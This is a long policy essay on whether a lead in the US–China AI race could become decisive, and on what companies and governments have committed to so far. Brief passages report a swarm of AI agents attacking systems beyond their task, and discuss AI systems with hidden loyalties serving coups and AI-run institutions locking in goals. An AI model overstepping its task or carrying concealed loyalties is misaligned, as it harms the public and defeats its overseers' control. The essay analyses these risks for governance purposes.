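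Missile defence also can't stop bombs that don't arrive by missile. A state that feared a perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, because the stronger side usually won. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear damage, so the side that cares more can win. The American economy is already roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

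This argument applies only to states that have nuclear weapons, and most do not. It also assumes that the defender has time to respond, which Fearon acknowledges could matter in conventional war. He has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks such a system would create even worse problems. Some of the countermeasures are frightening too, and a peace that depended on bombs hidden in the other side's cities might not last long.

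### How a fixed head start can grow

The opposing argument starts from the speed of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, because the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, so industry would grow much faster too.

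They use a toy model to show what this could do to a small lead. Two economies follow the same path, e^(t^n), where t is time, but one of them is ahead by a fixed period c. The leader's economy is then larger than the follower's by a factor of

e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

If n is 1, growth is ordinary exponential and the ratio stays constant, at about 2.7 when c = 1. If n is 2, the growth rate keeps rising, and with the same c the ratio is about 20 at t = 1, 150 at t = 2 and 1,100 at t = 3. The follower still reaches each level exactly one period after the leader, but the lead becomes more valuable because much more happens in each successive period.

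Even with steady growth, a lead of a given number of months is worth more when industry doubles quickly:

| Time industry takes to double | Leader's size relative to follower: 8-month lead | Leader's size relative to follower: 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 256 times | 17 million times |

Eight months is close to recent estimates of the American lead over China, and 24 months is the upper end of what Anthropic wants that lead to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse get a doubling time of about 30 months by assuming that automated factories take two years to build and use three quarters of their capacity to build more factories. They get a doubling time of six months by assuming that a robot costs $100,000 and soon earns back its price. They think peak growth could be faster, with doubling times of days or weeks, but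 they don't claim to know.

The model leaves out copying and limits on resources. If both economies eventually reached the same ceiling, the ratio would fall back towards one, unless the leader had already taken what the follower needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the leader might do this by buying up minerals and sites for power stations, building solar farms on the high seas or in space, filing patents on a huge scale, or shaping international regulations while it still had the most influence.

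Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a gradual lead is unlikely to become decisive. The losing states would see the result coming and could sabotage the project or steal from it, and the technology would spread across borders anyway. In their view, only a sudden leap in capability could give one state a decisive military advantage. Such a leap would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system, so the winner is most likely to lose control in the same situation where racing would bring the greatest reward.

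A larger economy alone would not answer Fearon's argument, as North Korea shows. The leader would need something new, such as a reliable way to find every submarine, before its rival had adapted. This looks unlikely if the lead is eight months and factories take years to build. If industry doubled every month, the rival would have little time to adapt, just as a general in 1925 could hardly have planned for satellites and atomic bombs arriving within ten years. Fearon's case would then be much weaker.

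### How long the present lead is

In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) found the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while on the tests DeepSeek itself chose, the gap had looked like about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some of them were not public. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on graduate-level science questions, close to the 96 per cent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 32 per cent on difficult hacking problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times V4 Pro's.

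This is close to the gap over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other measures make the race look much closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7 per cent. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one popular ranking. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model significantly behind the newest leading models at cyber tasks, which matter more for military advantage.

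By December the gap seemed to be widening. 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that no Chinese model was in the top ten of an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had made its tests harder in October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, so part of the change comes from the new tests. The author suspects American companies are also beginning to benefit from AI that helps improve itself.

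These comparisons cover only released models, so they could miss a large lead inside a company. They also measure performance on tests, and no test shows how many months of AI progress it would take to threaten a nuclear deterrent.

### What a leader could do before rivals catch up

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing what the United States would do if it built AGI a year or two before China. Chinese leaders would then know that AGI is possible, learn a good deal about how to build it, and hurry to build their own. Meanwhile, the United States could hack Chinese projects on a massive scale, bomb them, buy China off with a share of the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern doesn't accept asking the AGI for a plan as an answer, because the AGI may only be able to offer options that the United States has already refused.

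Gwern's list leaves out some better uses of a lead. The United States could use it for safety research, for defences that would still work after China caught up, or for the kind of late offer that Aschenbrenner proposed. But all of these would have to fit into the same few months. His six-month safety pause would leave two months of an eight-month lead to negotiate with a frightened rival.

How badly deferral turns out depends on what kind of lead the race produces.

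| Lead | Who can still choose | What goes wrong after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None that is decisive | Several states, which have to bargain | Leaders wait for a victory that never comes |
| Temporary | The leader, for months or a few years | It has to settle everything at once, and may be tempted to use force before the lead ends |
| Permanent | Only the winner | Nobody can correct the winner |

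Scott Alexander argues for the first row in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Nobody won a race for electricity or cars in a way that changed who ruled the world. Unless AI suddenly begins to improve itself without limit, he thinks it is more like stealth aircraft, where a country that falls behind has slightly worse aircraft, than nuclear weapons, where it has none. If he is right, waiting does less harm between countries because each will still need the others' agreement later, though they would have to stop waiting for somebody to win.

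A temporary lead gives the leader a reason to keep its word, because it may need its partners again. A permanent lead would remove that reason. The winner could take as long as it wanted to choose well, but everyone else would depend on its willingness to do so.

### What a race settles without anyone deciding

Even if no state can dominate another, a race could change who holds power inside the leading state. Fearon's argument does not cover this case, because a legislature has no nuclear weapons to deter a president or a company.

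One way is secrecy. Katzke and Futerman expect a racing government to build superintelligence quickly, secretly and without public input. But they doubt that the government could hide the project from its rival, which could watch electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Secrecy might therefore keep the government's own citizens in the dark more effectively than foreign intelligence, as it did in the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew about before Truman did. Legislators who don't know what a system can do have no reason to demand limits on it.

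A race also favours large central projects, which are easier to fund and guard. The people who run one would gain an advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over foreign rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. These leaders would be hard to replace once progress became very fast, because political terms usually last years and replacing a chief executive can take months. Whoever happened to hold these posts at the start would probably make the most important decisions.

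In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group might exploit this. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. A company executive or engineer could hide such a loyalty in systems that appear to obey the law, which the army might then buy. Or a few people could keep the best systems for themselves and plan a coup with help that nobody else could match. The paper's recommendations include testing models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. Both would be harder in a race, since tests take time and wider access makes leaks more likely.

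Coups usually need many people's help, and automation reduces that number. Suppose that each person an illegal order depends on has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that everyone goes along is about 0.5 per cent if the order depends on fifty people and 59 per cent if it depends on five. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their choices are not independent, but an order that depends on fewer people is still less likely to be blocked. Aschenbrenner relies partly on officers who refuse illegal orders, but the military advantage he expects would come largely from machines that replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a company with very fast robot factories might build an army from nothing.

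Each replacement could be sensible on its own. A drone can do a dangerous job without risking a pilot, and software can process benefit claims faster than clerks can. Human refusal could stop mattering without anyone deciding that it should, and it may be hard to say afterwards when that happened.

Rules written early can outlast the people who wrote them. The Outer Space Treaty has governed space almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new space agreements by about 2027, when few diplomats will have thought about robot industry in orbit. Countries are also setting the first norms for autonomous weapons. AI companies are writing model specifications, and later versions may inherit what the early ones say about whom to obey. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions,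 for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A company in a hurry may never discuss that choice with outsiders.

People can still change most such rules with effort. Lock-in is worse because it could remove the usual causes of change, such as dictators dying, successors having other ideas, and supporters losing faith. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that an institution run by AI could avoid all of these. It could store its goals digitally, compare many copies to correct any errors, and consult unchanged AI systems about how to apply the goals to new situations. They think such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power backed it. They consider this feasible, but the institution would still have to survive outside attack and its founders' mistakes.

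MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a smaller version, in which a regime keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies. They also warn that AI systems built to enforce a treaty could keep enforcing it after both sides had come to regret it. So the tools that could make a winner's promise believable could also make a bad settlement permanent.

Finally, institutions may be too slow to use the time they have. After Pfizer announced the results of its Covid vaccine trial in 2020, American regulators took almost a month to hold their advisory meeting on the vaccine, perhaps partly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times as fast as usual, the four years that Intelsat's members needed for their final agreements would contain forty years of technical change. At that speed, the Cuban Missile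 Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, later wrote that the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

### The case for speed and central control

Supporters of racing can reply that a leader who gets far enough ahead has time to slow down, consult more people and finish its rules while its rivals are still behind. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that how much time it has depends on how quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from China's own chips, data and researchers, and would continue. The rest depends on the United States, through channels such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation.

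If American companies stopped frontier work with an eight-month lead, Chinese companies would catch up in eight months at their old pace, or 16 at half that pace. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, which found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. Their pace also depends on chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A pause might therefore last longer than the published gap suggests.

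Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project would probably be tolerable to China only if China thought it had a good chance of winning, and that a race that close would leave the United States no time to spare. Their claim may be too strong, since China has so far tolerated an American lead of about seven months without attacking data centres. But Chinese leaders may not yet believe that the lead could become decisive.

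Some central control would also make AI safer. A government can guard a few sites better than many, and companies under one authority have less reason to cut corners to beat each other. Fearon worries less about conquest than about AI that helps small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and restricting access would help prevent that. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, so restricting only closed models would not delay such groups for long.

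A government could keep the systems in one place without giving one person command of them. For instance, it could hold the model in a single guarded facility and require two branches of government to approve certain uses. Divided control would protect less well against an outside attack on the facility, and approvals could be slow in an emergency.

The hardest reply to answer is that losing to a worse government would leave fewer options than winning badly. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent if it builds superintelligence, and the chance that China will build it first at 20 per cent if it does not. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence.

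They argue that the two countries can escape this because each would prefer that neither built it. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will too. But the numbers are invented, and if holding back together were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A government that distrusted its rival would then race unless inspections or some other evidence changed its mind.

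This reply justifies avoiding rules that would give away the lead while a rival keeps racing. It is a much weaker argument against rules that barely slow anyone down. For example, a law on who may order an AI-enabled attack would take lawyers and legislators time to write, but would require very little work from engineers.

### Which decisions can wait

A decision can safely wait if the right people will still be able to make it later, they will know more by then, and nobody needs the answer in the meantime. Most decisions that a race leaves open fail at least one of these tests, but many of them need only a temporary answer.

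| Decision | When to make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order the use of the most capable systems, and who must consent | Now | Someone will have to give orders from the day they work, and whoever holds the power may later refuse to share it |
| Whether automated forces and offices may carry out illegal orders | Before each deployment | Afterwards there may be too few people left to refuse |
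| How to test for hidden loyalties | Before each deployment | A disloyal system could help to build its successors |
| Whether to promise nuclear-armed rivals that the leader will not threaten their survival | Now, in a simple form | The promise does most of its work before the race ends |
| Who gets access to advanced models | Provisional rule | Narrow access concentrates power and wide access spreads dangerous knowledge, and the balance will change |
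| Autonomous weapons and claims in space | Provisional rule | Precedents last, but nobody knows what the technology will be |
| A minimum share of the gains for the losers | Provisional rule | The losers need some assurance, but nobody can value the gains yet |
| The legal standing of AI systems | Provisional rule | Nobody knows whether they are or will be conscious |
| The exact division of medicines, income and distant resources | Later | Nobody has invented or reached most of them |
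| Humanity's long-term values, or a permanent world constitution | Later | A mistake could last indefinitely |

Few of the entries depend on who is right about the size of the lead. A country needs a chain of command for its AI systems whether those systems can defeat every other army or only its own citizens. The value of promising not to disarm nuclear-armed rivals does depend on the lead, but there is a case for the promise either way. If Fearon is right, the leader gives up only something it could never have done. If he is wrong, the promise may be what stops those rivals from attacking. The promise would still need backing, such as the deposits that Patell and Guest suggest.

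Access is the most difficult of these issues. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many people to have superintelligent advice, but without the parts that would help someone design a bioweapon. Nobody has shown that developers can reliably remove those parts and keep the rest, so a government might start by giving the legislature, the courts and the opposition the same access as the executive, and widen access as safeguards improve.

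Provisional rules can become permanent if nobody revisits them, so it matters what happens when they expire. American presidents can keep renewing emergency powers unless Congress overrides a veto. If a president's authority over an AI system instead lapsed unless Congress voted to extend it, the president would have to ask Congress to renew it. This would work only if the president still obeyed the law when the authority ran out, which is a reason to start with short terms and to settle the rule on illegal orders first.

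The decisions at the bottom of the table will need some protection now to stay open. A company could train its values into systems that later run public services, or two governments could have AI systems enforce a treaty that nobody can end. Governments could agree now that nobody may build an institution or an AI system that later generations cannot change, while leaving the long-term questions unanswered.

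## What governments and AI companies have committed to so far

AI companies have answered some of these questions in advance, usually in documents they wrote and can change. Governments have put much less in writing. The oldest company promises date from 2018, when AGI looked remote, so there has been time to see how they fared as the stakes rose.

### OpenAI: a promise to yield and a cap on profits

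In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

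OpenAI's promise is unusual because it covers what the company will do if it is losing. Keeping it could make the end of a race much calmer. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, how close it is and what counts as help, and no outsider can enforce the promise. OpenAI would most likely have to make these decisions just after falling behind, when it would have a strong reason to find fault with the leader's safety. It has not announced that any rival meets the conditions.

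The company went further on money in 2019, when it created a profit-making arm under its nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get whatever remained once all investors had reached their caps. These terms settled part of how profits would be divided before anyone knew whether there would be any.

In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would replace its caps on investors' returns with ordinary shares. He wrote that the old structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". After the restructuring that October, the nonprofit owned about 26 per cent of the company and held a warrant for more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

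Leaving the warrant aside, a simple calculation shows who gains from the change. Let C be the total that investors could have received under the caps, and V the total that the company eventually pays its owners. Under the caps the nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was below C. It now gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when

V = C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

If the company does only moderately well, the nonprofit is better off with shares than with the profit caps. But if the company is worth ten times the most that investors could have received under the caps, the nonprofit gets 26 per cent of the total instead of 90 per cent. It therefore loses most if one company ends up with extraordinary wealth, which is the case the caps were meant for. Altman expects many companies to share the market, in which case that loss may never occur. If he is wrong, restoring the caps would mean taking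 property from shareholders who had just become very rich and powerful.

In October 2025, OpenAI loosened a related promise. It had excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft, its largest outside investor, could license. The new agreement extended Microsoft's rights to 2032 and included models built after AGI.

An earlier OpenAI plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees, law professors and Nobel laureates opposed this in an open letter, arguing that it would hand perhaps the most powerful technology ever created to a company with duties to its shareholders. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, its safety committee can halt a release, and the directors may not consider shareholders' interests in safety decisions. The attorneys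 general could insist on these terms because they have legal authority over charities, but nobody had similar authority over the promise to assist a rival.

In July 2023 OpenAI made a smaller pledge, to give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The pledge failed within a year. The team's two leaders left the following May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

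### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, and the company said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause alone. Anthropic would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports and outside reviews.

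Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also said its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not made the rules it had hoped to encourage by example. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

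Anthropic's original promise was easy to make in 2023 because no model was close to the dangerous levels. Keeping it would have hurt the company only if it lacked safeguards while rivals were close behind, and it revised the promise as that situation approached. This resembles the commitment problem between states, although here competition changed the company's incentives before anyone had won the race.

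The new condition is probably more believable because it requires less, but it could also fail in a new way. If every leading company adopted it, only the leader would ever have to stop. When several companies are within a few months of each other, each can sincerely believe that another is ahead, so all of them might continue.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 does bear directly on how a winner might use its power. In it, the company instructs the models to refuse to help any person or group seize illegitimate control, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This is a modest example of what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, and it has the weaknesses they describe. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-use models but not all its specialised ones, and Anthropic can amend it or train a successor on different principles.

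### The dispute over military uses

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million. The company did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the term "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day the new scaling policy came out, he gave Amodei until the end of the week to accept that term.

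Amodei refused two days later, giving a different reason for each limit. He regarded mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine records that agencies can buy without a warrant. His only argument against autonomous weapons was that present systems were too unreliable, and he offered to help the department improve them. The limit on autonomous weapons was therefore provisional, and lifting it would depend on someone judging that the technology was ready.

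Defence officials said they had no plans for either use and that existing law and policy already covered both. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could conduct. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. It accepted all lawful uses but said its contract and technical safeguards excluded the same two uses. After heavy criticism, it tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later.

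Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Some of Anthropic's critics thought an unelected company was trying to overrule an elected government, while Hegseth's critics saw the government as trying to ruin a firm for refusing a contract term. Both criticisms had some merit, because Congress had not decided who may set such limits. A legislature could have taken up that question years earlier, but Anthropic and the government tried to settle it in four days, under an ultimatum.

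The department could be firm because other companies had comparable models. A company with a decisive lead would have been much harder to replace. It might have made the government accept its limits, which would have reassured only people who trusted the company.

### What the pacing proposals buy time for

In the autumn, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet".

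His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

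Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models are far more informative, so he would spend an extra year or two mainly on technical alignment research. He added that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that he would welcome more time for public deliberation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a voluntary 14-day wait.

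*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also put off training its next model. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic delayed the training voluntarily, nine months after giving up its promise to pause. That is some evidence of good intentions, but a rival or a regulator could not have counted on it in advance.

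The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median figures from a model with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
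| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Even the longest of these delays is short for a political decision. In 1945 the US Senate approved the UN Charter about a month after the signing, but diplomats had been working on the text since Dumbarton Oaks the year before. Five extra months could help a legislature pass an already drafted law, but would not be long enough to start from nothing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

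Part of his proposed legislation would let the government block a company from releasing a model, or from training or using one internally, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects serious difficulties but still prefers this to letting companies judge their own risks. Such a law would leave open who could check the government's own power, and the five principles contain no rule on what a government may do with the models it allows.

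Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and he believes the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States should pause soon, show China that it is serious and negotiate a joint slowdown such as Plan A. The United States would resume development only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

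If Amodei is right about the danger, giving priority to alignment makes sense, because a government that loses control of its AI cannot decide how it will be used. But lawyers and legislators could work on a settlement during the same months without taking researchers away from safety. Neither the training delay nor the 14-day wait includes a task or a deadline for them.

### What Washington has asked of the companies

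The Trump administration's 2025 plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), asked little of AI companies. By September 2026 the White House wanted more, and on the 29th Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

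The accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but its signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law later (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

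That may be too dismissive, since audits can reveal problems that boards would rather not see, and Amodei credits the accord with encouraging steps like his embedded evaluators. The accord's controls and audits are meant to make the companies' models safe, but they don't limit the president's use of those models, even though he signed it too.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September 2026. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence, with another exchange by November, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, in China's account, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse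 of AI. Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

An incident channel could keep a mistake from leading to war. If a Chinese data centre failed, for example, officials in Beijing could ask whether Americans had sabotaged it, though they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. He also recalled Trump's view that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China.

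Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi also wanted the technology to remain under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement between Trump and Xi that is closer to a rule. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second standard covers far less than the first, since most military decisions are minor. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep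 humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

It extends a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake. They offer little protection against a leader who deliberately uses a decisive advantage, because a president who personally ordered AI systems to disable China's nuclear forces would meet the requirement for human involvement.

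Neither the United States nor China has published a rule on how it would use a decisive lead in AI. China set a precedent for such a rule in October 1964, when it promised on the day of its first nuclear test never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Many American officials doubt that promise, and China could break it, but other countries can at least check whether China's forces and training are consistent with it.

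### A deal that leaves China second

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for slower development. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a Lawfare article written after those calls (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

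Their premise fits the bargaining theory. Suppose China is eight months behind the United States and both countries agree to progress at half their present speed. China would then need 16 months to reach today's American level. The gap in capability would stay the same, but the delay before China caught up to that level would double. An agreement that looked fair in Washington could therefore prolong the period that worries Beijing most. China might still accept it if the United States gave it some protection during those months, or if China feared losing control of AI more than it feared the American lead.

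Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls and its lead. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic likewise expects safety talks to go best when America is well ahead. A long lead may persuade China that racing is hopeless, but it also makes a promise of equal treatment harder to believe.

Chips are the most obvious means of throttling. Washington can restrict them now, so it can make the threat without winning the race first. But a restriction already in force helps in bargaining only if the United States would lift it in return for something. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in overseas data centres. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy while it builds its own supply, though he thinks it is many years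 behind. If China catches up sooner than he expects, US leverage will also shrink sooner.

A threat can also backfire. If Beijing believed that Washington was about to choke off China's AI industry, it would have reason to act before its position weakened. Salib and Goldstein's approach would be safer if the United States said clearly what China would get for slowing down and delivered some of it at the start.

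### What company promises can show about governments

The table pairs the decisions that a race leaves open with the most relevant commitments made so far. Checks on companies and checks on the government are in separate rows.

| Decision | Main commitment so far | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Force against rivals | The reported understanding on human involvement | Either leader |
| Guarantees to other states | None specific to AI; the UN Charter bans attacks in general | A permanent member of the Security Council can veto enforcement |
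| Checks on a company | The nonprofit's control of OpenAI; Anthropic's embedded evaluators | OpenAI, if the attorneys general allowed it; Anthropic, by itself |
| Checks on the government | Anthropic's two limits on military use | The government, by changing supplier |
| Division of the gains | The OpenAI nonprofit's shares | OpenAI could dilute them by issuing more |
| Values built to last | Company documents such as Claude's constitution | The company that wrote them |

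The companies revised their promises while they were still competing, and no AI company has yet won the race. Their record is therefore better evidence of how companies act under competitive pressure, which governments also face, than of how a winner would act without it. A company that dropped its promise to pause because rivals were close might be more willing to pause with a long lead, as Anthropic's new policy implies. But a winner might also find new reasons to keep everything it had gained.

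Companies also have to obey courts, and can use them against a government. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control partly because two attorneys general could have gone to court, and Anthropic could ask a judge to restrain the defence department. No foreign court could restrain a state with a decisive advantage, and its own courts could do so only while its officials obeyed them. A government's broken promise might also be harder to notice. Anthropic published its new policy and journalists compared it with the old one, whereas a change in a classified military programme could stay secret for years.

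In other ways, governments can bind themselves more firmly than companies can. A company's board can revise a policy quickly, while repealing a federal statute takes both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. A treaty also gives other countries a commitment they can hold a government to. The failure of several voluntary pledges is therefore a weak argument against passing laws, though it is a fairly good reason not to rely on the pledges in the meantime.

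Companies' promises don't bind governments. Anthropic could refuse to sell, but it could not stop the defence department from buying a similar system elsewhere. If a government took over an AI company's project, as Aschenbrenner expects, it would acquire the models and perhaps most of the engineers, and could immediately discard the company's usage policy.
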